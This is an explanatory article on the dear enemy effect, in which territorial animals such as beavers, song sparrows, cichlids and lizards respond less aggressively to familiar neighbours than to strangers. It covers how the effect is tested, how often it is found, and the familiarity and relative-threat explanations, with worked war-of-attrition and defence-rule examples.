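# The dear enemy effect: why territorial animals often fight familiar neighbours less than strangers

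## What the dear enemy effect is, how it is tested and how often it is found

Many animals that defend a territory against their own species react less strongly to intruding neighbours than to intruding strangers, a difference biologists call the dear enemy effect. It occurs in Eurasian beavers, whose families each hold a stretch of water and bank and mark it by leaving scent on small mounds of mud and plants. Rosell and Bjørkøyli (2002), in *A test of the dear enemy phenomenon in the Eurasian beaver*, gave 39 beaver families a choice between two artificial mounds, one with scent from an adult male of a neighbouring family and one with scent from an adult male without a territory. The beavers sniffed the stranger's scent for longer. When the scent was castoreum, a strong-smelling secretion that beavers use in marking, they also spent longer standing on the stranger's mound on their hind feet,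 pawing at it or covering it with their own scent. When the mounds were left out overnight, the beavers had responded more strongly to the stranger's by morning.

The term "dear enemy" is older than most of the evidence for the effect. Christensen and Radford (2018), in *Dear enemies or nasty neighbors*, a review of animals that hold territories in groups, credit it to James Fisher, a British ornithologist who wrote about the social life of birds in 1954. The neighbour is an enemy because it is still a rival for space, food and mates, and a territory owner may well threaten or chase it. It is "dear" only in the sense that the owner responds less aggressively to it than to a stranger.

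A territory is an area that an animal, a pair or a group defends against others of its species. A neighbour is the holder of an adjoining territory. A stranger is an animal of the same species that holds a territory farther away or none at all. Adults without a territory are called floaters, and they are often looking for one to take. Resource-holding potential, a term from the study of animal fights, is an animal's ability to win a fight over a resource. Size, strength and condition all affect it. Some authors call it "resource-holding power".

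Neighbour-stranger discrimination is any difference in how a territory owner responds to neighbours and strangers. The dear enemy effect is the case in which the owner is less aggressive towards neighbours than towards strangers. The opposite is the nasty neighbour effect, which was named in a 2007 study that found it in banded mongooses. Both terms describe relative aggression, so an owner that attacks both neighbours and strangers still shows the dear enemy effect if it attacks strangers harder.

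### Three ways of staging an intrusion

Researchers seldom wait for a real trespasser. They fake one, or bring one in, and watch the owner.

Researchers usually test birds with song playback. They record the songs of a neighbour and a stranger, put a loudspeaker at the boundary the owner shares with that neighbour, and play the two recordings on separate occasions. They then note how soon the owner comes, how close it gets, how much it sings back and how long it stays agitated. In work reviewed by Christensen and Radford, green woodhoopoes, African birds that live in groups and call in chorus, responded less strongly to a neighbouring group's chorus than to an unfamiliar group's when the sound came from the expected boundary. Because both recordings are played from the same loudspeaker in the same place, only the voice differs. But since there is no intruder to fight, playback measures only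 how readily an owner responds to a signal. Inferring actual fighting from that response is an assumption, though usually a fair one.

Researchers test many mammals with scent, as they test birds with playback. The experimenter puts down urine, droppings or a gland secretion from a known donor and records how long the resident sniffs, and whether it paws at the mark or covers it. Eurasian badgers, like beavers, react more to the marks of strange groups than to those of neighbours. A scent mark may be hours old, so the test measures the resident's reaction to a past visit. Sniffing is also hard to interpret, since a resident may linger over a strange scent because it is alarmed or because it has more to find out.

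The third method is the staged encounter, in which the experimenter puts a live neighbour or stranger into the owner's territory, or puts the two animals together in a tank or a neutral arena. The observer can then count displays, chases and bites, which are the behaviours the theory is about. But unlike a loudspeaker or a scent mark, a live intruder can affect the result by how it behaves. A stranger that panics or attacks first will change what the owner does, so the owner's aggression score partly reflects the intruder's behaviour.

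### What can change the answer

The choice of stranger is perhaps the easiest part of a test to overlook. Rosell and Bjørkøyli used floaters, which are animals without territories. Other experimenters use owners of distant territories, because they are easier to find and record. Both count as strangers, but they might want different things, since only the distant owner already has land. They may also differ in familiarity. Residents can come to know a floater that has stayed in the area for weeks, and *Dominance and Territoriality*, a symposium paper on birds, accordingly lists familiar animals without territories separately from strangers. Two studies of one species could therefore reach opposite results, with no mistake in either, if one used local floaters and the other used owners from far away.

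A few experiments have tested how responses vary with the distance between territories. Briefer, Rybak and Aubin (2010), in *Are Unfamiliar Neighbours Considered to Be Dear-Enemies?*, played skylarks the songs of adjoining neighbours, males a few territories away, and strangers. Skylarks that settle in the same place share parts of their song, a local dialect, so the male a few territories away was an unfamiliar bird whose song was partly familiar. Most studies have only two categories, neighbour and stranger, and have to put such a bird in one of them. *Distant neighbours* (2020) examined the same question in Eurasian beavers, because earlier work had dealt mainly with neighbours that share a border, and described the beavers' responses as dependent on context.

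Dialect also complicates playback experiments. If a stranger's song comes from too far away, the owner may respond to the foreign dialect rather than to the singer being unfamiliar. In *Subspecies status and methods explain strength of response*, Parker, Greig and colleagues pooled experiments that compared songbirds' responses to local and foreign song. They attributed part of the variation to the methods and part to whether the foreign singers belonged to another subspecies. If a very foreign song sounded less like a rival, an owner would respond to it weakly, and the experiment could miss a real dear enemy effect.

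The location of a test matters because an animal is a neighbour only in relation to a particular boundary. Male little owls respond less to a neighbour's hoots than to a stranger's when the hoots come from the neighbour's usual direction. When the same hoots come from elsewhere, the owls respond as they would to a stranger's. An experimenter who puts the loudspeaker in the middle of the territory, or on the wrong side of it, is therefore testing the response to a neighbour out of place. A neutral arena removes both the boundary and the ownership of territory. Less aggression between former neighbours in an arena shows that the animals recognise each other, or are at least used to each other, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave at home.

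The result can also depend on which behaviour is measured. In the beaver study, the researchers tested anal gland secretion as well as castoreum. During the evening watches, the beavers sniffed a stranger's anal gland secretion for longer than a neighbour's but did not respond to it more aggressively. They therefore discriminated between neighbours and strangers with both scents when judged by sniffing, but only with castoreum when judged by aggression.

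Whether a species appears to show the dear enemy effect can also depend on whether a study measures hormones or behaviour. *Dear Enemies Elicit Lower Androgen Responses to Territorial Challenges than Unfamiliar Intruders* reports that, as expected, territorial males of a cichlid fish had a smaller rise in androgens, the hormones that include testosterone, when the intruder was a neighbour. *Male song sparrows have elevated testosterone in response to neighbors versus strangers* predicted that males of this North American songbird would have more testosterone after hearing a stranger's song, but found more after a neighbour's. This does not necessarily mean that song sparrows treat neighbours as the greater threat, since testosterone also rises for reasons other than aggression. But a study that used testosterone as its measure of aggression would classify the song sparrow as a "nasty neighbour"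 species, even though behavioural tests have found the dear enemy effect in it.

Three early playback studies found that song sparrows discriminated weakly between neighbours and strangers or not at all, and the species became the standard example for the idea that birds with many songs are poor at recognising their neighbours. Stoddard, Beecher and colleagues then ran their own playbacks and found strong discrimination (*Strong Neighbor-Stranger Discrimination in Song Sparrows*, 1990). Differences between populations might explain some of the disagreement. But since studies of the same species can differ this much, a single failure to find the effect in another species is weak evidence that it is absent there.

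Observers' expectations can also bias the results. Someone has to decide whether a beaver was pawing or merely standing, and that person often knows which mound was the stranger's. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* examines this problem in a related field, the study of how animals tell members of their own nest from outsiders. It compares trials whose scorers knew which animals they were watching with trials whose scorers did not. Blind scoring, in which the scorer doesn't know which stimulus is the stranger's, takes little effort in a playback or scent experiment.

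### How often researchers find it

The broadest count is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others after putting them on a common scale. Werba, Stuckert and colleagues (2022), in *Stranger danger*, gathered data from 138 studies of 105 species in eight taxonomic classes (large divisions such as birds or mammals). They first searched a database of scientific journals for the phrase "dear enemy", which gave 221 hits, then ran wider searches in Google Scholar, one of which returned more than 68,000. They kept only studies that mentioned the dear enemy hypothesis, the nasty neighbour effect or neighbour-stranger discrimination in the abstract, directly tested individuals' territorial responses to their own species, and gave a measure of variance, which is needed to judge how precise a result is. Where figures were missing, they wrote to the original researchers.

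Werba and colleagues conclude that the effect is common and that it is most clearly associated with an animal's taxonomic class and breeding status. In *Enemies are not always dear*, Moser-Purdy, MacDougall-Shackleton and Mennill tested male song sparrows at different stages of their mates' fertility. The males were less aggressive towards neighbours than strangers only while the female was not fertile, so a one-week study in spring could find the effect or miss it depending on its timing.

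The meta-analysis's third result was that the way researchers measured aggression influenced how likely they were to detect a dear enemy response, so the other two results need to be read with caution. Some of the variation between species is therefore due to differences in method. Researchers tend to use playback for birds, scent for mammals, and arenas for fish and lizards, so differences between taxonomic classes may also be partly due to method. Separating the effects of class and method would take studies that used several methods on one species, or one method across several classes.

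The selection rules could also exclude relevant studies. They would miss a study in which researchers recorded responses to neighbours and strangers for another purpose, saw no difference and left the matter out of the abstract. Read strictly, the rule about individual responses also excludes many experiments on animals that defend territories in groups. That could matter a good deal, because Christensen and Radford mention a suggestion in the literature that the nasty neighbour effect may predominate in social species, while the dear enemy effect may be more common among animals that live alone or in pairs.

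*Frenemies in Fur*, by von Schmalensee, Stefánsson and colleagues, is a separate review of mammals. It covers 63 studies of 48 species in 23 families, with rodents, carnivores and primates the best represented, according to the University of Iceland, where the lead author was a doctoral student. Several species showed the dear enemy effect in some circumstances and the nasty neighbour effect in others. The team wanted to know whether social mammals, which have more practice at telling individuals apart, discriminate more than solitary ones. They concluded that the ability is widespread among mammals, both social and solitary.

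In a conference abstract from an earlier stage of the same review, von Schmalensee, Stefánsson and Pálsson (2023) reported the dear enemy effect in 34 species and in 82% of the studies that had confirmed neighbour-stranger discrimination. That percentage excludes studies that found no difference. If, hypothetically, 40 out of 100 studies had found no difference, 82% of the remaining 60 would be about 49, so just under half of all the studies would have found the effect. The 82% indicates that mammals mostly favour the neighbour when they discriminate, but it does not measure how often they discriminate.

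The review also contains new data on the American mink, an invasive species in Iceland. The mink lives alone and has a reputation for attacking its own kind. Between 1996 and 2007, von Schmalensee and Stefánsson radio-tracked 66 tagged mink in three parts of the country and noted any untagged mink they saw. Nearly every sighting was of a single animal, but on 50 occasions they saw two or more unrelated mink together. The researchers counted tagged mink with territories in the study area as neighbours. Meetings between these neighbours were more likely to be friendly or neutral, and aggression was more common when at least one of the animals was untagged.

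These were real encounters between free animals, which are valuable and rare in this literature. But nobody controlled the place, the season or the sex of the mink that met. Untagged animals were counted as strangers, though some may have been residents that were never trapped. Such mistakes would mostly make the observed contrast smaller, so they are no reason to doubt that it exists. Mink that enter traps may also differ in temperament from mink that avoid them, so part of the contrast could come from which animals were tagged. This possibility is more serious, and it would be hard to rule out with 50 encounters.

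### What the counts leave out

Every count of this kind depends on what researchers chose to publish and which animals they chose to study. Studies that find a clear difference are more likely to be published than studies that find none, which statisticians call the file drawer problem, so averages across the published work come out too large. Some null results on neighbours and strangers do get published, such as the scent experiment in *Neighborhood bully*, in which wild Alpine marmots responded alike to neighbouring and strange males, but nobody knows how many others did not. Selective publication should do more to inflate the share of species that discriminate between neighbours and strangers than to inflate the dear enemy effect relative to its opposite, since strong nasty neighbour results are also likely to be published. This may have been less true in the early decades, when researchers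 generally assumed that the dear enemy pattern held for all territorial systems, an assumption that Temeles (1994) set out to examine in *The role of neighbours in territorial systems*.

The opposite error is also possible, because a study with few animals can easily miss a real difference. *Metaanalysis*, a textbook chapter, explains that such results shouldn't be counted as evidence of "no effect", because a non-significant result often means only that the estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero. Christensen and Radford list low statistical power as one reason why neighbours and strangers sometimes seem to get the same response. The two may also pose an equal threat, or some members of a group may respond more to neighbours and others more to strangers, so that the differences cancel. A simple tally of studies for and against the effect doesn't distinguish between these explanations.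 A meta-analysis, which pools effect sizes, handles small samples much better, but pooling doesn't recover results that were never published.

The choice of species could distort the evidence more than either. Dochtermann, Sekhar and Nakagawa, in *Ungeneralizable generalizations*, reviewed 15 meta-analyses of animal behaviour and found that 65% of the estimates came from vertebrates, which make up about 5% of animal species. In their worked example, 75 estimates from vertebrates average 0.5 and 25 from invertebrates average −0.5, giving an overall average of 0.25. Weighting the two groups by their share of living species changes that average to −0.45, which reverses the conclusion. The effect was milder in real cases, where reweighting typically moved the averages by 35%. It changed the sign in 3 of 43 comparisons, and 10 of the 43 gained or lost statistical significance.

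The 35% figure can't be applied to *Stranger danger*, which appeared in a journal outside the three that Dochtermann and colleagues searched, and their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. A census of all animals also may not be the right standard, because the dear enemy effect can exist only in species that hold territories, and the ratio of vertebrates to invertebrates among those need not be 5 to 95. The general concern still stands, because most of the work on neighbours and strangers has been on birds, which sing in response to recordings played through loudspeakers. Among mammals, behavioural ecologists neglected solitary species for decades, according to *The secret social life of solitary mammals*, and assumed that such animals met only to mate or fight. The Icelandic mink data exist because von Schmalensee, who was studying how mink use their habitat, kept seeing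 unrelated animals behave in ways that looked friendly.

A larger and fairer sample of species would still not explain why owners are less aggressive towards neighbours. Werba and colleagues say that their data could not separate the competing explanations. This is because the standard experiment compares a neighbour that is familiar, has land and will return with a stranger that is unfamiliar and, if it is a floater, has no land and may never return. The owner might be responding to any of these differences, and an experiment that varies them all together will give the same result whichever it is.

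## The familiarity explanation: neighbours have less to find out by fighting

An owner that has displayed, called or fought across the same boundary for weeks has had many chances to learn how strong its neighbour is and how long it will persist, but no such chance with a stranger. According to the familiarity explanation, this difference is enough to produce the dear enemy effect, even if the neighbour and the stranger want exactly the same thing. Fights take time and energy and sometimes cause injury. Many happen only because neither animal yet knows who would win, which neighbours have mostly settled already.

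The explanation is appealing largely because it requires little of the animals. A territory owner has to respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar rivals, but it doesn't have to return favours, punish offences or foresee anything.

Biologists have proposed three versions of this explanation. Ydenberg, Giraldeau and Falls argued in 1988 that animals familiar with each other make fewer mistakes about which would win a fight. Getty suggested in 1989 that animals fight partly to learn about each other, so they have little left to learn by fighting a neighbour. In the simplest version, habituation, an owner gets used to its neighbour much as people get used to traffic noise.

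### The asymmetric war of attrition

Ydenberg and his co-authors built their argument on a war of attrition, a contest won by the side willing to persist longer. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) sets out the basic form, in which two animals display at each other, both spending time and energy, until one leaves. Winning is worth V, measured in the same units as what the animals spend. If the two animals are alike, no fixed limit on what an animal will spend can be evolutionarily stable, meaning a population using it could always be invaded by a rare mutant with a different limit. The stable strategy is to have a constant chance of giving up at each moment, which makes the limits vary from contest to contest around an average of V.

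Both animals keep spending until the lower of their two limits is reached, which happens at V/2 on average. Each animal therefore spends an average of V/2 for an even chance of winning V, so its expected gain is zero. Together they spend the whole value of the prize. If both could predict the winner from some sign beforehand, they could avoid spending any of it.

Real opponents usually differ, and Hammerstein and Parker (1981) analysed such contests in *The asymmetric war of attrition*. Each animal has its own value for the resource, V, and its own loss per minute of contest, K. Dividing V by K gives the time after which the animal's losses would equal the resource's value to it. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein derived the rule that an animal should fight if its V/K is higher than its opponent's and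 retreat if it is lower.

Suppose an owner values a disputed strip of land at 12 units and loses 2 units for every minute it contests the strip. Its ratio is 6, so it would break even after six minutes. A smaller rival values the strip at 15 units but tires faster and loses 5 units a minute, so its ratio is 3 and it would break even after three minutes. If both animals judge this correctly, the rival should leave at once, because staying would mean losing 5 units a minute without getting any closer to winning. The owner then keeps the strip, and neither animal loses anything in a contest.

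Now let the rival wrongly take itself for the likely winner and hold out for three minutes before leaving. It has lost 15 units and gained nothing, and the owner has spent 6 units to keep a strip worth 12. The error has cost them 21 units between them, which is more than the strip is worth to either. (In the full model, an animal doesn't fix its time in this way but draws it at random from a range that depends on the role it believes it has.)

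A long fight therefore happens only when both animals expect to win. Suppose each side misjudges its role with probability e, independently of the other. Both expect to win when the true winner judges correctly (probability 1 − e) and the true loser misjudges (probability e), so the chance of a long fight is e(1 − e). If e is 0.3, as it might be between strangers, about one meeting in five leads to a long fight. If e is 0.02, as it might be between old neighbours, about one in fifty does. Nobody has measured e in wild animals, so these figures only illustrate how steeply fighting could fall as judgement improves. Independence is also a simplifying assumption. If weaker animals tend to overrate themselves while stronger ones judge well, there will be more fights than the formula gives for the average error.

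Strangers are likely to misjudge each other because they have not seen each other's past behaviour. Oxford University Press' *A Detailed Description of Three Conflict Resolution Models*, a supplement to a textbook on animal communication, points out that the model requires animals to assess each other before the contest starts. Body size is easy to see, but energy reserves, experience and motivation are much harder to judge, and a neighbour's past behaviour is one of the few guides to them. University of Maryland's *Neighbors as 'dear enemies'* treats the ratio of value to cost as easier to assess between neighbours than between an owner and a floater.

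The rule that the animal with the lower ratio quits is less secure than the arithmetic suggests. Maynard Smith and Parker found that a "paradoxical" convention, in which the animal with less to gain persists and the other gives way, can also be stable once a population has it, though it would not evolve in a population that began by ignoring the difference. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that a war of attrition of this kind can have a continuum of stable outcomes. Parker and Rubenstein noticed that if losers always leave at once, winners never have to show how long they would have stayed, so selection stops maintaining their willingness to stay. Occasional mistakes keep that willingness under selection. For neighbours, it may matter most that both expect the same animal to give way, and their shared history could create that expectation even where the ratios are hard to judge.

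### Fighting as a way to learn

Ydenberg and his co-authors treat a long fight as an accident that benefits neither side. Getty proposes instead that fighting can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, because it reveals the opponent's resource-holding potential. An animal has already learned this about a neighbour from earlier fights, so it has less reason to fight that neighbour again.

The sequential assessment model, which the Oxford supplement also describes, shows how such learning could work within one contest. Two animals start with no useful idea of their relative fighting ability. Each exchange of displays gives both animals an estimate with some random error, and they average these estimates. After n exchanges, the typical error is the error of a single estimate divided by the square root of n, so four exchanges halve it and 25 reduce it to a fifth. An animal gives up once it is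 confident enough that it is the weaker. Evenly matched animals take longest because they need a precise estimate to detect a small difference. If neighbours carry their estimates over from earlier meetings, they begin each new contest with most of the assessment already done.

Maynard Smith and Parker had worked through a simpler case, in which contests end sooner when each round is a better guide to the next. They compared it to two rams butting heads. The prize is worth 10 points, and an animal loses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points for losing the first, second, third, fourth and fifth rounds. When the stronger animal wins every round, the stable strategy is to leave after losing the first. When it wins only 70% of rounds, a loss is a weaker guide to the next round, and an animal should leave only after losing the third. When the two animals are equal, a loss gives no information, and 72% of contestants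 carry on until they have lost the fourth.

Grewal, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, modelled learning over many meetings between the same two animals. In each round, an animal either fights ("Hawk") or displays and backs down if attacked ("Dove"). Two Doves share a resource worth 1, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight. The first animal wins a fight with probability (1 + z)/2, where z is the difference in strength between the animals and lies between −1 and 1. A difference of 0.3 gives the stronger animal a 65% chance of winning.

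At first, neither animal knows z, and both fight every time. After each fight, they update their estimates of z using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. An animal that expects to gain from fighting moves its probability of playing Hawk a step towards 1, and one that expects to lose moves it a step towards 0. In Grewal and colleagues' simulations, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so an animal that consistently expects to lose fights less than half the time after seven rounds.

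When the true difference in strength was 0.3 and fighting did fairly little harm, the weaker animal stopped fighting after an initial period, while the stronger one played Hawk for all 200 rounds. With these values, the weaker animal's expected gain from fighting becomes negative once it estimates the difference at more than about 0.15, so it needs only a rough idea of its disadvantage. Aggression fell because the animals learned their relative strength, and it would have fallen sooner if they had met more often.

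When Grewal and colleagues made fighting more harmful, both animals gave up fighting and shared the resource. This is hard to explain by better information alone, because with perfect knowledge the stronger animal would have expected to gain by fighting and would have dominated. Two animals that believe they are equally strong both expect such a harmful fight to leave them worse off, so they can stop before the stronger one discovers its advantage. Peace between neighbours could therefore depend partly on their not knowing which of them is stronger.

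The model describes animals that live in groups and form dominance hierarchies, so applying it to neighbours on separate territories extends it beyond its original subject. It also assumes that each animal's strength stays constant. Grewal and colleagues give the red deer stag as an exception, since weeks of guarding females with little chance to eat can leave a stag much weaker than at the start of the season. A neighbour's estimate of that stag's strength would soon be out of date, and on Getty's account the neighbour would benefit from fighting again to update it.

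### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. A bird that hears the same song from the same tree every morning, and loses nothing, may respond a little less each time. The bird doesn't have to estimate who would win a fight, so its response could fade even if the singer were much stronger.

Habituation may be compatible with the other two versions. They concern why natural selection would favour restraint towards neighbours, and habituation is a mechanism that could produce that restraint. Selection might favour animals that habituate readily to neighbours because fights with neighbours are wasteful. But the versions differ in how they predict experience will affect behaviour. If owners are learning about fighting ability, an owner that has just lost to a neighbour should behave differently from one that has just won. If they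 are only habituating, harmless exposure should be enough to reduce aggression, and more exposure should reduce it further.

### The 2015 cichlid experiment

The experiment in *Dear Enemies Elicit Lower Androgen Responses to Territorial Challenges than Unfamiliar Intruders* tested the last of these predictions. The researchers placed 15 male Mozambique tilapia, an African cichlid fish, each in an aquarium with another male behind a transparent partition. For eight days the two could see each other and exchange chemical signals but could not touch. Then, for four days, each resident faced two intruders a day for ten minutes each: its neighbour and a different stranger each day. The order of the intruders alternated, and the scoring was blind.

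Two features make this a good test of familiarity. The strangers, like the neighbours, held territories in their own tanks, so the experiment did not compare territory holders with floaters. The researchers also matched the intruders for size and made sure the resident was always the largest fish.

Residents displayed sooner, more often and for longer at strangers than at familiar intruders (p = 0.006 for the number of displays), and they attacked strangers more (p = 0.041). The two kinds of intruder had the same status, and the researchers had corrected these measures for the intruders' behaviour, so it's hard to explain the difference by anything other than familiarity. So eight days of looking at a rival through a partition were enough to produce a dear enemy effect in displays and attacks.

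However, residents fought neighbours more often than strangers (p = 0.049) and for longer (p = 0.044). Fighting meant gripping jaws and pushing, or rushing at each other head to head. The researchers could not correct this measure for the intruder's behaviour, because both fish take part in a fight, and they suggest that neighbours may have acted differently because they knew the resident's territory. The result could also be due to chance, given the sample of 15 fish, the many measures and p-values this close to 0.05.

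Another interpretation comes from a later version of the sequential assessment model, in which animals begin with low-risk displays and move on to riskier behaviour once they can learn nothing more from displaying. The neighbours had displayed to each other through a partition for eight days but had never been able to test each other by force. They may have skipped the displays and gone straight to fighting to learn what the displays hadn't shown them. That would fit Getty's account well, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

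Habituation explained the behaviour poorly. Over the four days, residents became quicker to display and to attack, and they displayed more. By the third day they treated neighbours and strangers alike on every measure. On the fourth they again displayed at and attacked strangers more than neighbours, so the dear enemy effect had not simply worn off. The researchers suggest that repeated intrusions led residents to reassess their neighbours as a greater threat. This is plausible, since a neighbour that keeps entering the territory is no longer a stimulus without consequence.

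The researchers measured 11-ketotestosterone, the main androgen linked to male aggression in bony fish, in urine collected after the first and fourth days' tests. On the first day, the hormone response was weaker to neighbours than to strangers, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). By the fourth day, levels had fallen overall (p < 0.001) and no longer differed clearly between the two intruders. The androgen response therefore seems to have habituated while the aggression did not, so a fading hormone response can't be what keeps neighbours peaceful in this species.

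### Longer contests between lizard neighbours

A similar mixture of milder and longer contests occurs in the wild. Whiting (1999), in *When to be neighbourly*, studied Augrabies flat lizards, whose males defend patches of rock beside the Orange River in South Africa. He threw bread crumbs to draw intruders towards 12 resident males. Residents challenged neighbours at an average distance of 23 centimetres and other males at 123. They chased neighbours for 2.5 centimetres and other males for about 150.

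When Whiting watched natural encounters, residents were again milder towards neighbours, but their contests with neighbours lasted longer, averaging 23.4 seconds compared with 3.0 seconds for contests with other males. Without one 141-second contest, the average for neighbours would still be about 10 seconds. Neighbours mostly displayed without touching, and 60% of their contests ended in a draw.

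Whiting reads his results as support for the war of attrition because aggression was lower between more familiar males, though he did not measure how it changed with the distance between territories. The ratios of value to cost may explain why contests between neighbours were long, even though animals that know their roles should settle quickly. Males that were not neighbours were generally passing through on the way to food or a sleeping crevice, so they had little reason to hold their ground and left almost at once. Two neighbours at a shared boundary both want the same rock and may be closely matched. Under the model, near equals can have long contests however well they know each other, so familiarity should shorten contests only when one side has a clear advantage to discover.

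### The problem of reversals

The main objection to the familiarity explanation is that it can account for less aggression towards neighbours than strangers, but not more. Owners nearly always know their neighbours better than they know strangers, so if familiarity were all that mattered, they might sometimes treat the two alike but should never be more aggressive towards neighbours. Yet *Dominance and Territoriality* notes that species defending feeding territories often are more aggressive towards neighbours, and in some birds the response to neighbours changes with the season while the neighbours stay the same.

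Defenders of this explanation can reply that knowing an opponent doesn't remove the thing in dispute. In the model by Grewal and colleagues, when fighting does little harm relative to the value of the prize and the animals are nearly equal, both expect to gain from a fight, and they go on fighting however much they learn. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, gives another reason why animals may fight even when their roles are clear. If winning contests is a major part of reproductive success, an animal that always accepted the losing role would leave few descendants. Selection therefore won't favour accepting that role, and an animal in it may fight even when it knows the odds are poor.

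The reply explains why well-informed neighbours might fight, but not why an owner would fight them harder than strangers. A fight with a stranger would be over the same prize, with added uncertainty. For an owner to fight a neighbour harder, the neighbour has to threaten something that the stranger doesn't, or threaten it more. Moser-Purdy and colleagues point out that in song sparrows, for example, a neighbour may father some of the young in the owner's nest. Knowing the neighbour's strength does nothing to prevent that.

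## The relative-threat explanation: neighbours usually have less to take

According to the relative-threat explanation, owners respond less to neighbours because the strength of their response depends on how much an intruder could take, however well they know the intruder. A floater, an animal without a territory, gains a place to live and breed if it drives an owner out, and the owner loses everything it had there. A neighbour already has a territory, so it may want a few more metres of ground or a mating with the owner's partner, but it seldom needs the whole territory.

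Temeles argued for this view in 1994 after reviewing studies of different kinds of territory. The dear enemy effect tended to be present on territories used for breeding and several other purposes, and absent on those used only for feeding. An owner that feeds, nests and mates in one place has much more to lose to a floater than to a neighbour. On a feeding territory, neighbours and strangers want the same food, and a neighbour may want more than its own territory provides. Christensen and Radford add that when food levels fluctuate, a neighbour may have reason to take over the whole feeding territory.

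Owners of feeding territories also meet the same neighbours repeatedly, so if familiarity caused the effect, it should appear on both kinds of territory. Temeles therefore took the difference as evidence against the familiarity explanation. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because he compared studies of different species in different conditions. For instance, if animals hold some feeding territories for only a few days, neighbours there have had little time to become familiar with each other.

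He also found that, among birds that nest in colonies, whether an owner was milder towards neighbours than strangers depended on the distance to the nearest nest. This comparison is between more similar cases, since all the birds were defending nest sites. But distance could affect both how well two birds know each other and how much one can take from the other.

### A rule for when to defend

A simple rule captures the idea. An owner should defend against an intruder when

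(p0 − p1)V > c

Here p0 is the chance that the owner will lose something if it does nothing, and p1 is the chance that it will lose it despite defending. V is how much the loss would harm the owner, and c is how much defending would harm it, both measured in the same units, such as the number of surviving young. The left side of the rule is the average harm that defence prevents.

Suppose an owner always loses 1 unit by defending its territory. A stranger could take the whole territory, worth 10 units, and defence lowers the chance of that from 0.20 to 0.05. Defence then prevents an average loss of (0.20 − 0.05) × 10 = 1.5, so it is worthwhile. A neighbour could take a strip worth 1 unit, and defence lowers the chance of that from 0.30 to 0.10. This prevents an average loss of only (0.30 − 0.10) × 1 = 0.2, so the owner does better not to defend. The neighbour is more likely than the stranger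 to take something, but it would take much less.

Now suppose the owner's mate is fertile, and the owner could lose 8 to the same neighbour, mostly because the neighbour could father young in the owner's nest. With the same chances as before, defence prevents an average loss of (0.30 − 0.10) × 8 = 1.6. The owner should now defend against the neighbour about as readily as against the stranger, even though it knows the neighbour at least as well as it did a week earlier.

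On feeding territories, the rule suggests that the neighbour could get the stronger response. If the neighbour and the stranger could each take food worth 10, and their chances of success were the same as before, defence would prevent an average loss of 2.0 to the neighbour and 1.5 to the stranger. If the two were about equally likely to succeed, they could get similar responses.

These numbers are invented, and the rule gives only a yes or no, whereas experimenters usually measure how strongly an owner responds. An owner that can respond at several levels should increase its defence until any further increase would cost more than the loss it prevents. The ordering of intruders will often be the same, but it need not be. An intruder might be so strong that defence lowers the chance of losing the whole territory only from 0.90 to 0.85. Defence would then prevent an average loss of 0.5 at a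 cost of 1, so the owner should give way, even though this intruder is the most dangerous in these examples.

The rule does not include how well the owner knows the intruder. But the owner still has to recognise a neighbour as a neighbour, and it usually does so from past acquaintance. Familiarity could therefore be necessary for the dear enemy effect even if relative threat is the reason for it. To separate the two, researchers need to find cases in which the threat from a neighbour changes while familiarity stays the same, or the other way round.

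### The same neighbours at different times of year

Skylarks' response to neighbours changes during the breeding season. Briefer, Rybak and Aubin (2008), in *When to be a dear enemy*, played the songs of neighbours and strangers to territory owners at three points in the season. In the middle, when territories were stable, owners were less aggressive towards neighbours than towards strangers. This difference was absent at the beginning, while males were settling and forming pairs, and at the end, when young birds were becoming independent and the area was more crowded.

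The result from the beginning of the season fits either explanation. Males that have just settled are still disputing boundaries, so a neighbour could take a good deal of land, but they have also had little time to get to know each other. The result from the end of the season is more useful because the owners had by then lived beside their neighbours for months. If familiarity were enough, the effect should have been strongest then.

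It is less clear that relative threat explains what happens at the end of the season. The newly independent young are mostly strangers to the owners, and some may soon want territories. If they changed the relative threat at all, one might expect them to make strangers more dangerous and the dear enemy effect stronger. Perhaps crowding led neighbours to challenge their boundaries again, but this explanation would need evidence of what the neighbours were doing.

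*Extra-Pair Mating and Evolution of Cooperative Neighbourhoods*, a modelling paper, offers another interpretation of the skylark season. A male that has mated with the female next door may have young in her nest, which gives him a reason to leave it alone. The model therefore predicts a dear enemy effect from fertilisation until the young leave the nest, and intense competition at other times. The paper puts the share of skylark young that come from such matings at 20%. On this account, neighbours are less of a threat in the middle of the season because they too could lose young if the nest failed. This is still a relative-threat explanation, but it depends on the neighbour's interest in the nest and has little to do with stable boundaries.

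Moser-Purdy and colleagues tested a more specific prediction in song sparrows. A neighbour can father young in the owner's nest only while the owner's mate is fertile, so the owner should be less tolerant of neighbours during that period. They worked with 29 males in Ontario in the springs of 2015 and 2016 and analysed results from 22, excluding two that never responded, three that never paired and two that moved. They put a loudspeaker ten metres inside each territory, near the boundary with the neighbour whose song they were using. They played each male three minutes of the neighbour's song and three minutes of a stranger's, at least 20 minutes apart, and alternated which came first. They repeated the tests through the season to cover the fertile and non-fertile periods of each male's mate.

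The researchers tested the same males repeatedly, so differences between individuals can't explain why the dear enemy effect disappeared while a male's mate was fertile. Growing familiarity can't easily explain it either, because familiarity should have increased steadily over the tests, which ran from pair formation through the fertile period to incubation.

The result matches the third case in the worked example, where the neighbour becomes about as great a threat as the stranger. But a stranger can father young too, so the threat from strangers should also rise while the female is fertile. Christensen and Radford describe neighbours and strangers as posing a similar threat to paternity at that time. If so, because strangers could also take the territory, they should remain the greater threat overall and the dear enemy effect should persist.

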